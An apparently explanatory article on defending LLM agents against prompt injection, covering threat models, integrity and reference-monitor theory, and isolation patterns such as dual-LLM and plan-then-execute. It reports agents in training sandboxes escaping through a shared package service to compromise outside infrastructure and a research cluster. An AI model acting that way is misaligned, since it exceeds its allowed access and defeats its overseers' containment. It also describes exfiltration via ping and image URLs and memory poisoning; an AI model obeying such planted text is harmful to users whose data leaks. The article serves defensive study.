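# Preventing Untrusted Content from Authorising Privileged Tool Calls: Prompt Injection Defences and How to Test Them

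## How injected text turns into tool calls

Prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker writes instructions into text that the model will read, and the model follows them as though they came from its legitimate user or developer. The attack matters most when the model drives an agent, which can call tools to read data or take actions. An agent with access to a mailbox, a file store and a payment account can send email, delete files and spend money, so an attacker who steers the agent can do these things too.

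A privileged tool call is one that changes state, spends money, discloses private data or contacts the outside world. One family of defences arranges the surrounding software so that planted text cannot authorise a privileged call even when it misleads the model. Whether that can work depends on how planted text influences the model.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents run in much the same way:

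1. The software around the model, often called the harness, assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. The model generates text. This is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, with the tool's name and its arguments.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final message.

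Note that the model never executes anything itself. It emits text that names a tool, and ordinary software decides whether to run the call.

A planted instruction can take effect many tool calls after the agent fetches it, because it can stay in the prompt. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. A web page that the agent fetched at the third call is therefore still part of the model's input at the thirtieth, unless the harness has compacted the history to save space.

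### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious instruction into the conversation. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. David C's December 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line of text in their CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it.

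The distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection matters for agents with tools, although some writers drop it. In indirect injection, the attacker writes the instruction and the agent carries it out with the victim's privileges. Untrusted content means any text the agent reads that an attacker could have written or altered, including web pages, emails, files and most tool results.

The same failure can happen without an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email client in which the model had instructions to summarise some emails and never act on requests inside them. In one email, a colleague planning a team event asked for a quick reply to confirm receipt. The model called the send-email tool, treating a request meant for the human reader as a command.

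### One stream of tokens

The model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, the integers that stand for pieces of text. This sequence contains the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of Daniel's email. The harness labels each part with a role. OpenAI's interface, for example, ranks messages as system, developer, user and assistant, in decreasing order of priority, and developers train models to give higher-ranked text more weight. But *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, a 2026 study, correctly describes this ranking as a training objective, "not an architectural guarantee". The labels influence the model's output in the same way as all the other tokens.

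Zverev and colleagues turned the problem into something measurable. Take a task prompt $s$, a piece of data $d$ and a short extra instruction $x$, the probe. Run the model $g$ once with the probe among the data and once with the probe among the instructions, and compare the two distributions of outputs:

$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\; \mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a measure of how different the two distributions are, and $g$'s two arguments are its instructions and its data. The score would be zero for a model that concatenated both arguments, because it would behave identically in both runs, and high for a model that never treated data as instructions.

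This can't be computed directly because the set of possible outputs is far too large, so the researchers used a proxy. Each of the 9,160 items in their dataset has a "witness", a word that should appear in the output only if the model carries out the probe. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a business report, the probe asks what a group of crows is called, and the witness is "murder". The researchers took the items where the witness appears when the probe is in the instructions, and the score is the share of those items where the witness does not appear when the probe is in the data instead. None of the models they tested separated instructions from data well, and prompt engineering and fine-tuning either failed to help much or made the model less useful.

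Those were single-turn tests on models from 2024. Many crude injections fail on newer models, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) still found that models identify who is speaking more by how the text sounds than by its role label.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have seen this kind of confusion before with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a string, the database runs any SQL in that input. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the query with blanks in it, and the database parses it before the program fills the blanks with the visitor's input. The query's structure is already fixed by then, so nothing in the input can become a command.

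In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) group prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting. They argue that structural fixes worked against these older attacks where attempts to recognise malicious input had not.

Prompt injection differs from SQL injection because SQL has a grammar that lets a program determine exactly where a command ends and a value begins. Natural language has no such grammar, and training has taught the model to follow instructions wherever they occur. David C therefore thinks the comparison is dangerous, because it leads developers to expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. He prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged party can cause to act on its behalf. Because he considers the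 model inherently confusable, he argues that developers can reduce the likelihood and damage of an attack but should not expect to rule one out.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) highlights a second difference. A database never has a good reason to execute a visitor's surname, but an agent often should follow instructions it finds while working, such as those in a tool's description or a downloaded skill file. So even a perfect method for spotting instructions would not determine which ones the agent may act on.

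Another limit of parameterised SQL queries also applies here. They stop input from becoming a command, but they don't ensure that the input is true, so a visitor can still enter someone else's name.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

People often disagree about whether a defence works because they make different assumptions about what the attacker can do, so the threat model needs to be stated. The one from Narisetty and colleagues is now standard. In it, the attacker writes the content of at least one untrusted source. They know how the system works, including the defence, and can revise their text to get past it. They don't control the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. They want to cause an action the user didn't intend or obtain data the agent can access.

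Assuming that the attacker knows the defence may look pessimistic, but anyone can sign up for a commercial agent and probe it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and treats the model itself as an untrusted component. Security must then hold however the model behaves, which requires the enforcing software to be correct and every relevant action to pass through it. A forbidden call that the software blocks before execution doesn't count as a breach, even if the model fully followed the injected instructions.

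The user's own words count as trusted in this threat model. That is a simplification, since a user can paste in text from a hostile web page without noticing what it contains.

### A document for Bob

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) discusses an assistant that receives the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". The assistant has to find the meeting notes, extract the document's name and Bob's email address from them, fetch the document from the drive and email it to him.

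Suppose that someone else can edit the notes, or that somebody pasted an outsider's message into them. With no defence in place, a planted instruction could have any of these effects:

- It could add a call that the user never requested, for instance one that forwards the whole mailbox to a stranger.
- It could replace Bob's address, so that the right document goes to the wrong person.
- It could replace the document's name, so that a confidential file goes out instead.
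- It could change only the wording of the covering email.

A changed address would not stand out in a log the way an extra call to forward the mailbox would. The log would show only the one search, one fetch and one email that the request implies, and the user did ask for the address to come from the notes. A defence that constrains only the sequence of calls therefore leaves the document exposed.

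### Detecting the text or limiting its effects

A detection defence relies on a model or classifier to recognise or resist malicious text. A classifier may screen each tool result before the agent reads it, or the developer may put delimiters around outside text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. Developers may also train the model to rank its instructions. A screening classifier runs outside the agent's model, but the outcome still depends on a learned guess about the text. These measures are easy to add and stop some attacks, but they don't limit what happens when the guess is wrong. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Willison considers a 99% detection rate a failing grade in application security because attackers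 will look for the other 1%. Attackers who adapt to the defence have broken most of the detection defences that researchers tested in this way.

A separation defence uses software outside the model to limit what untrusted content can cause, even when that content has changed what the model tries to do. This is possible because the harness in the agent loop can refuse a call that the model requests. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. They accept that such an agent can no longer take on arbitrary tasks. The protection also depends on the software's rules, since a rule that allows email to any address would let injected text send email to the attacker.

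### Measuring attacks and defences

Much of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for prompt injection attacks. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking) and fills them with dummy data. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security test cases.

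Ordinary code then checks what happened in the simulated mailbox or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

The results use two basic measures. Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's intended action. Task completion is the share of user tasks that the agent solves, and AgentDojo reports it both with and without an attack. Neither figure means much alone. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, and an agent that isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's plan has a rate close to zero. In line with this, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

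The 2024 scores are for models that vendors have since replaced, but one result is still useful. In a simple separation defence, the model picked the tools it would need before reading any untrusted data, and the harness switched off the rest. With GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The defence worked well when the user's task needed only reading and the attacker's needed sending or writing. It could not help in the 17% of cases where the tools for the task were also enough for the attack. Bob's document presents the same problem, because the assistant needs the email tool to do the job.

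### Injections on the public web

Planted instructions have also turned up outside the laboratory. In a study that SC Media dates to April 2026, Google searched for known injection phrases in snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month. Google's Gemini model sorted the matches, and human reviewers checked the results. Detections classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no absolute count, so the scale of the problem is unknown. Many of the injections were pranks, search-engine manipulation or attempts to keep AI agents away, and the few aimed at stealing data looked like experiments.

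*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages in about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive. That half covers some 1.2 billion addresses, so roughly one page in 124,000 contained an injection. Site operators had planted about 80% of the injections. The researchers then had 13 models summarise affected pages. Compliance with the injected instructions peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to around 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

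These numbers are probably lower bounds. Both teams found their candidates by matching known phrases, so they would have missed disguised injections. Neither team looked at private email or shared documents, where Bob's meeting notes would be.

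## What it means for untrusted content to authorise an action

To authorise a tool call is to give it the authority to run. The term comes from access control, where *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds permissions and is accountable for their use. An action is unauthorised when it goes against the wishes of whoever controls the information. In an agent, the user, the developer and the administrator can grant permissions. A web page's author can't, because nobody gave them authority over, for example, the user's mailbox.

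The property can be stated exactly. Let $T$ be everything the trusted parties have supplied, including the developer's rules and the user's request, and let $U$ be the untrusted content. Let $P(T)$ be the set of privileged calls that the trusted parties have permitted, and $C(T,U)$ the privileged calls that actually run. Untrusted content cannot authorise a call if

$$C(T,U) \subseteq P(T) \quad \text{for every } U.$$

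Because $P$ depends on $T$ and not on $U$, nothing an attacker writes can add a call to the permitted set, though it may still influence which of the permitted calls the agent makes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise requires that external content cannot expand permissions on its own.

This property limits what the agent may do but doesn't require it to do anything. An agent that makes no calls satisfies it, and so does one that an injection has caused to skip an email it should have sent. Saltzer and Schroeder list three kinds of security violation: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. The property addresses the first two but not denial of use.

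### Five kinds of influence

How much the property rules out depends on how detailed $P(T)$ is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The assistant reads the calendar, which may include entries that other people wrote, and then sends an email.

On a loose reading of "cannot authorise", the trusted parties decide only which tools the agent may use. On a strict reading, they also decide the arguments that determine a call's effect (such as the recipient, the amount or the file), how often the call may run and under what conditions. Planted text in the calendar could have five kinds of influence:

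| What the text influences | Example | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tool the agent calls | The agent also deletes an email | Excluded | Excluded |
| The call's arguments | The schedule goes to a stranger | Allowed | Excluded |
| Whether or how often the call runs | John Doe receives fifty copies | Allowed | Extra runs excluded |
| The content the call carries | The email gives the wrong time for a meeting | Allowed | Allowed |
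| The text shown to the user | The agent tells the user that the day is free | Outside the property | Outside the property |

The loose reading gives less protection than it seems to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits in advance to two harmless-looking commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

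The strict reading, by contrast, can block actions the user asked for. If a user says "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week", both the recipients and the number of emails have to come from the mailbox, so the assistant can't send anything until a trusted source confirms the list. It also can't use Bob's address from the meeting notes without that confirmation.

Content is hard to classify because the body of an email is technically an argument too. Both readings leave it open to outside text, since passing on such text is much of what people want agents to do. But an attacker could change an email so that it asks a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action, or hide confidential data in a reply using non-printing characters. The hidden data is also a disclosure, so a strict policy has to limit which private data can go into a message as well as who receives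 it.

### Biba's integrity rules

The idea that a program should lose privileges when it reads unreliable data dates from 1977, when Ken Biba set it out in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Military security rules at the time dealt mainly with who could read information, while Biba was concerned with who could change it. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes, which many people may read but which logistics programs depend on in a national emergency.

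His model divides a system into subjects, which act, and objects, which hold information, and gives each an integrity level $il$. Under what he called the low-water-mark policy, a subject $s$ that reads an object $o$ drops to the lower of the two levels:

$$il'(s) = \min\{il(s),\, il(o)\}$$

The subject may then modify an object, or invoke another subject, only if the target's level is no higher than its own. Information therefore can't move to a higher level, even through a chain of objects in which a subject reads each one and writes to the next. After reading an object, a subject's level is no higher than that object's, and the subject can't write above its own level, so the last object in the chain can't have a higher level than the first.

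Narisetty and colleagues apply this to agents. When the model reads a web page, its integrity level falls to that of the page, and from then on it may not cause a high-integrity action such as a payment. Both rules are needed because the first records the contamination and the second blocks the action.

Once a subject's level falls, it never rises again. Biba's report describes the policy as having "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lock itself out of objects it needs and can recover only by restarting. An agent would soon have this problem, since reading one web page early in a task would stop it from sending any email later.

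Biba's strict integrity policy avoids the problem by keeping levels fixed and forbidding subjects from reading lower-integrity objects. According to Young's university lecture slides, *Modeling Integrity*, this is the policy people usually mean by the "Biba model". Under it, a subject can't access many objects. A high-integrity planner could never read a web page, so something else would have to read it.

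The report also describes a more permissive ring policy, which lets a subject read anything and restricts only what it can modify or invoke. Under this policy, the program must check what it reads, and Biba expected some form of program verification to ensure that it did. An agent with restricted tools and unrestricted reading is in much the same position, except that nobody knows how to verify that a language model will handle hostile text correctly.

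### Reference monitors and least privilege

Biba's rules need a mechanism to enforce them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) had already described the reference monitor, which checks every access a program makes against a list of permissions. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, so Anderson's panel had to assume that a malicious user would have a legitimate account and could run arbitrary programs. The model in an agent is similar to that user, because it is already inside the system and may request anything.

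Anderson gave three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it can defeat it.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the checks for some program, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

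Anderson used these to criticise GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the machine suspended this check most of the time the operating system was working on a user's behalf. The operating system itself couldn't serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

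Saltzer and Schroeder add that the mechanism should be kept small because normal use doesn't reveal its flaws. Ordinary users don't try to do forbidden things, so months of operation without trouble are poor evidence that an agent's monitor works.

A language model makes a bad reference monitor by these standards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that there is no precise specification of what such a monitor should allow, so there is no way to prove that it will enforce the intended policy.

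Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. This makes $P(T)$ smaller, as the defence tested in AgentDojo did by switching off every tool the model hadn't picked for the task. Unlike Biba's rules, least privilege takes no account of where text came from. Saltzer and Schroeder's related principle of fail-safe defaults requires the monitor to refuse any call that no rule permits.

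Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to phone apps. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose the permissions in advance. The permissions an agent needs change with each request, and the request is in ordinary language.

### The argument and its premises

Together, these ideas give the case for separation defences:

1. Injected text may fool the model into requesting any call.
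2. Every privileged call passes through a monitor before it runs.
3. The monitor's decision does not depend on the model's judgement of the text.
4. The labels or rules that the monitor uses are correct.
5. Therefore, injected text cannot authorise a privileged call.

The conclusion follows as long as "correct" means that the rules permit only what the trusted parties intended and that no label marks untrusted content as trusted. If the rules just list tools, the argument establishes only the loose reading.

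**The model may be fooled.** This assumption is a concession to the attacker, and the conclusion would hold without it, but it affects how developers should build the monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a possible attacker of the monitor. The monitor must therefore withstand hostile requests, just as an operating system's kernel must safely handle any call from a malicious program.

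**Every privileged call passes through the monitor.** This can fail through routes that nobody thought of as tool calls. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents ran in separate sandboxes during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation. The sandboxes restricted direct network connections, but the agents could use a shared service for fetching software packages. It could make outside requests for them and had shared storage they could use to communicate. The agents then compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them, so this wasn't prompt injection, but injected text could exploit the same kind of gap.

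A vulnerability in ChatGPT's macOS app let prompt injections in untrusted documents or websites plant instructions in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the data. A monitor that checked only calls to the agent's named tools would not have detected the request for the image.

**The monitor does not rely on the model's judgement.** A developer can break this premise by asking a second model whether a call looks safe, since that model may read the attacker's text too. Letting a model write the rules can also break it, though less obviously. Progent, a separation defence, uses ordinary deterministic code to check the name and arguments of each call. But in the default configuration that Narisetty and colleagues tested, it also lets a language model widen the rules in response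 to tool results, so untrusted text can influence $P$.

**The labels or rules are correct.** This is the weakest premise in practice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its rules allowed `ping` without approval. An injection hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out in the address that `ping` looked up, even if the monitor enforced its rules perfectly.

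*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy captures what people wanted, and calls checking this an open research problem. Labels have the same weakness. Biba writes that his strict policy protects information only to the extent that people have assigned integrity levels properly, and an agent's labels can be forged, missing or lost. Untrusted text can also influence a choice without being copied into an argument, and labels that follow only copied data will miss this.

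### Pasted text and meeting requests

The threat model assumes that the user's words are trusted, so when a user pastes in an attacker's text, that text becomes part of $T$ and helps determine what is in $P(T)$. The attack will still work even if the monitor sees every call and applies its rules exactly, because the text was wrongly labelled as trusted.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest removing the user's prompt from the model's context once the agent has turned it into an action such as a database query. This stops pasted instructions from shaping the final reply, but they can still influence the query. An interface could label pasted text as untrusted, but users sometimes paste a colleague's instructions because they want the agent to follow them.

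Narisetty and colleagues imagine a user who tells the agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add it to the calendar. This case is difficult even though the email is correctly labelled and there may be no attack, because untrusted text has to determine whether a privileged call runs and what its arguments are. The loose reading permits this, but the strict reading forbids it until a trusted party endorses the event.

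The user could instead permit the agent in advance to create one event on the user's own calendar, without inviting anyone else. The authority then comes from the user, and the email supplies only the time and the title. An attacker could still put a false meeting on the calendar, but anyone who can send a meeting request could do that anyway. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that collects invoices. An attacker can get a malicious file classed as an invoice, but could have achieved the same by sending an actual invoice.

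This comparison with what the attacker could do honestly is a useful test, but it doesn't settle every case. Narisetty and colleagues say nobody has a principled account of which tasks of this kind can be made secure, and they consider this the deepest open problem in the area.

### Harm done by text alone

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a contract, and planted text makes the agent leave out a penalty clause. The agent calls no privileged tool, so the property holds, but the user may still sign a bad contract. Narisetty and colleagues note that protecting actions does not prevent misleading text, and that CaMeL, a separation defence published in 2025, explicitly excludes this kind of harm from its aims.

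A false summary can also lead to a privileged call by misleading the user. If an agent wrongly reports that an invoice is genuine, the user may tell it to pay. The payment is then authorised in every sense used here, because the user gave the instruction and the monitor was right to allow it. A confirmation prompt would help little, since the user already believes the invoice is genuine. Preventing this requires an accurate summary, and a monitor of tool calls doesn't check accuracy. Detection defences and links to the original text are still useful here, though they offer no guarantee.

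The exclusion applies only to text that is displayed and has no other effect. If the application automatically loads an image from an address in the agent's reply, it contacts an external server and may disclose private data. Loading the image is therefore a privileged action and must pass through the monitor like any other.

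## Keeping the planning model away from untrusted text

Under Biba's strict policy, a separate component must read web pages for the planner. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues catalogue six patterns for building agents along these lines. Five isolate the untrusted text by controlling which model reads it and what can pass from it to whatever chooses the tool calls. In the sixth, code-then-execute, the model writes a program, and CaMeL builds on this by tracking where each value came from.

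Bob's document is a useful test of these patterns, because the agent can't send it unless something reads the meeting notes.

### Action selector

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates the user's request into one or more calls from a fixed menu and never receives their results. A shop's customer service bot might have three options: fetch a link to the customer's last order, or point the customer to the password settings or the payment settings. A menu item can also be a template, such as a prepared database query with blanks for the model to fill.

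No model reads the tool results, so text planted in them can't influence any call. The user's prompt still determines which item runs. If the user has pasted in an attacker's text, that text could make the model select the wrong item, but only from the menu.

The drawback is that someone has to write the menu in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this design for an assistant that finds and sorts files. They conclude that developers would have to do most of the work, and that the assistant would mostly lose the model's ability to search by meaning. An action selector couldn't send Bob his document, because it can't find out which one he asked for.

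### Context minimisation

An action selector also can't summarise or format results for the user. Context minimisation makes this possible. It removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into an action, then lets the model see the result. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions meant to extract a large discount, those instructions are gone by the time the model writes its reply from the offers in the database.

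For agents that work on the user's behalf, the pattern mainly helps when the user has pasted in someone else's text. It does not protect against injections in the database, because the model reads the query results.

Deleting the prompt also isn't enough if the model has copied part of it into text that the software keeps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, sends the summary to a database or a doctor, and then explains the answer to the patient. An instruction can survive in the summary, possibly in characters that the doctor can't see. The software could delete the summary too, but then the explanation can't respond to anything the patient said. It could instead restrict the summary to fixed fields with no free text, which works if the fields can describe the symptoms.

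### Plan-then-execute

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a list of tool calls from the user's request alone, before it reads any untrusted tool results. It then makes the calls, using earlier results to fill in later arguments, while software restricts it to the calls on the list. For Bob's document, the list would be a search of the notes, a fetch from the drive and an email. A planted instruction to delete the mailbox has no effect because that call isn't on the list.

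The plan can also set some of the arguments in advance. When the user names the recipient, as in a request to email John Doe, the plan can include the address. Bob's address is in the notes, so the plan has to leave it blank, and the model fills it in after reading text that an attacker may have edited.

In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), Dongol discusses an agent that a user has asked to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The plan makes one payment, so no invoice could cause the agent to pay Mallory £1,000 as well, or to delete the email afterwards, even if it contained instructions to do so. However, an injected instruction to change the payee to Mallory has the same result as an ordinary invoice with Mallory's name in the payee field. Dongol's definition of integrity therefore permits the changed payee and classes the problem as a weakness of the plan. This is a reasonable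 way to measure what the injection added, although the user's money still goes to Mallory.

The model also reads the planted text alongside whatever private data is in its context. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that answers meeting requests using the user's calendar and also holds a private reset code. An attacker's meeting request tells the model to include the code. Limiting the assistant to one email doesn't help, because the model can send the code first, and the software then blocks the planned reply. The software would have to check each call against the plan, and even then it couldn't guarantee that the text the model writes in the body of the email is safe.

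How much usefulness an agent loses under this pattern depends on its task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant would lose little, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on untrusted data. An agent that answers questions from a database would lose more, since it couldn't run another query based on the result of the first.

### Map-reduce

The map-reduce pattern is for agents that have to read many documents. The agent gives each document to a separate model that has no access to harmful tools (the map step), then combines the answers (the reduce step). For example, if the agent has to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, each model reads one file and returns true or false for whether it is one of those invoices. Another model then emails the matching files.

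Text planted in a file can corrupt the answer about that file, but it can't affect how the other models process theirs. The answer must also not carry that text into the reduce step, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give two ways to prevent this. The reduce step can be ordinary code that tolerates some false inputs, or it can be a model with tools, as long as software first checks that each answer has a harmless form, such as a number.

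The pattern works only when the task can be split into separate questions about each document. It could help find the right set of meeting notes, but it couldn't return Bob's address because each answer is only true or false.

### The dual-LLM pattern

Map-reduce is a special case of a more general design that Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed for assistants with access to private data and tools. It has three components:

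- The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and requests tool calls. It never reads untrusted text.
- The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The design assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any time.
- The orchestrator, which Willison calls the controller, is ordinary software. It runs the tools, passes text to the quarantined model and stores each result as a named variable.

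The orchestrator gives the privileged model the variables' names but not their contents. The privileged model can use a name as an argument in a later call, and the orchestrator substitutes the value only when that call runs. This resembles a parameterised SQL query.

For Bob's document, the steps could be as follows:

| Step | Call that the privileged model requests | What the orchestrator does |
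|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_notes("last meeting with Bob")` | Stores the text of the notes as `$VAR1` |
| 2 | `quarantined_llm("Name the document Bob asked for", $VAR1)` | Stores "Budget draft" as `$VAR2` |
| 3 | `quarantined_llm("Find Bob's email address", $VAR1)` | Stores "bob@example.com" as `$VAR3` |
| 4 | `fetch_document($VAR2)` | Stores the file as `$VAR4` |
| 5 | `send_email(to=$VAR3, attachment=$VAR4)` | Fills in both values and sends the email |

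In steps 2 and 3, the orchestrator replaces `$VAR1` with the notes and gives them to the quarantined model. The privileged model receives only a notice that each step has finished. In step 5, it sends a document to an address, though neither the document's name nor the address has appeared in its input.

Now suppose the notes contain an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. Only the quarantined model reads the instruction, and it can't call the email tool. It could return the instruction as the value of `$VAR2`, but the privileged model wouldn't see it. The orchestrator would look for a file with the instruction as its name and fail to find one.

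This protection works only if unfiltered output from the quarantined model never reaches the privileged model. Passing the output through more prompts doesn't make it safe, because a summary of a summary can still carry the injection. A small programming mistake could break this rule. For example, if step 4 failed and the orchestrator returned an error message quoting the missing file's name, the attacker's text would reach the model that has the tools.

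The user may also see the quarantined model's output, for example when they ask for a summary of an email. Willison would restrict links and images in that output to approved sites. He also warns that injected text could persuade the user to copy encoded data and paste it into an attacker's website. Separating the two models can't prevent this, because it involves no tool call.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. But it can improve privacy. Willison later noted that in CaMeL, which uses the same division, the quarantined model can be smaller and may run on the user's own device. The company that hosts the privileged model then never sees the contents of the user's notes.

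### An address chosen by the attacker

The dual-LLM pattern protects the plan but not the values that the quarantined model extracts. Willison acknowledged this flaw in April 2025, after reading about it in Google DeepMind's paper on CaMeL.

In step 3 of the example, text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The orchestrator stores this address as `$VAR3`, and step 5 sends the document to the attacker. The same method can change `$VAR2` to the name of a confidential file. With both changes, the attacker receives that file even though the agent makes exactly the five calls the privileged model requested.

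Checking the format of `$VAR3` wouldn't catch this, because the attacker's address is a valid email address. The pattern therefore satisfies the loose reading of "cannot authorise" but not the strict one.

Plan-then-execute leaves the same two values exposed, but adding a second, quarantined model limits what the model that reads the notes can access and do. The quarantined model has no tools and receives only the text in its current query. In a plan-then-execute agent, the model that reads the notes also requests the calls and may have other private data in its context.

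That advantage disappears if the developer also gives the quarantined model private data. Dongol sets out the pattern in Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker. In this pattern, an injection can't add a tool call but can make an answer wrong. In one example, the plan gives the quarantined model the user's private notes and an attacker's email, asks for a reply, and sends it. Without an injection, the reply would depend only on the email, but an injection makes the model quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends to the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a drafted email could carry a new injection to the user's coworkers.

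### What the quarantined model may return

With named variables alone, the privileged model can't base a decision on what a document contains. It could display a summary of Bob's message, but it couldn't check that the message was urgent before booking a meeting room.

Willison allowed one exception to the ban on returning output. The quarantined model may put text into one of a fixed set of categories, provided that software checks the answer before passing it on. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, extend this to other types of value that have no room for an instruction. Each type loses some information:

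- A Boolean is either true or false. It works for filtering, as in the search for invoices, but the privileged model doesn't learn the reason for the answer or anything the question failed to cover.
- A number can give a price, a score or a line in a file. A product review reduced to 2 out of 10 doesn't tell the agent whether the buyer disliked the colour or the battery caught fire.
- A choice from a fixed list can contain words, because the developer has written and checked every option. The developer has to anticipate what the agent will need, and anything else is lost. For bug reports, Jacob and colleagues wrote a list of about 50 categories.

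The quarantined model can return several such values in an array. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of arrays so that an attacker can't use a long one to encode text. Restricting each number to a narrow range helps for the same reason, since a large enough integer can encode a sentence.

The safety of short strings is harder to judge. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model could pass on function names of up to 30 characters. Willison doubts that this is safe, because an attacker could invent a function name that reads as an order to delete files.

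Restricting the type doesn't make the value true, and it may not keep private data secret. Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model read content from any source, on the grounds that it can't choose actions. But Dongol describes a plan that sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. If that model has read private notes as well as the attacker's email, an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, and the attacker learns one bit of information about them. Repeated queries could reveal more. So the developer should limit what goes into the quarantined model as well as what comes out, at least where outsiders can see what the agent does next.

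To help protect Bob's address, the orchestrator could have the quarantined model choose from a fixed list of the addresses in the user's contacts. An attacker who isn't in the contacts couldn't receive the document, although it might still go to the wrong colleague. A list gives good protection only if every option on it is acceptable, so the file name is harder to protect this way. A list of everything on the drive would include the confidential files.

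Jacob and colleagues measured the cost of restricted types in two everyday tasks, both using GPT-4o:

- In the shopping task, a quarantined model gave each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model saw the median scores. It completed 22.4% of 500 purchases correctly, compared with 21.8% for an undefended agent.
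- In the scheduling task, the quarantined model turned an email thread into a list of time slots. The agent arranged 91 of 100 meetings successfully, compared with 90 without the defence.

The attack success rate fell to zero in both tasks, from 31.7% for shopping and 63% for scheduling. This is expected, since the injected text never reaches the privileged model. The experiment used one fixed injection for each task, and neither was designed to falsify the scores or the time slots. The results therefore don't measure how much harm an attacker could do with false values of the right type. Jacob and colleagues accept that their method can't prevent this.

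### Screening CVs

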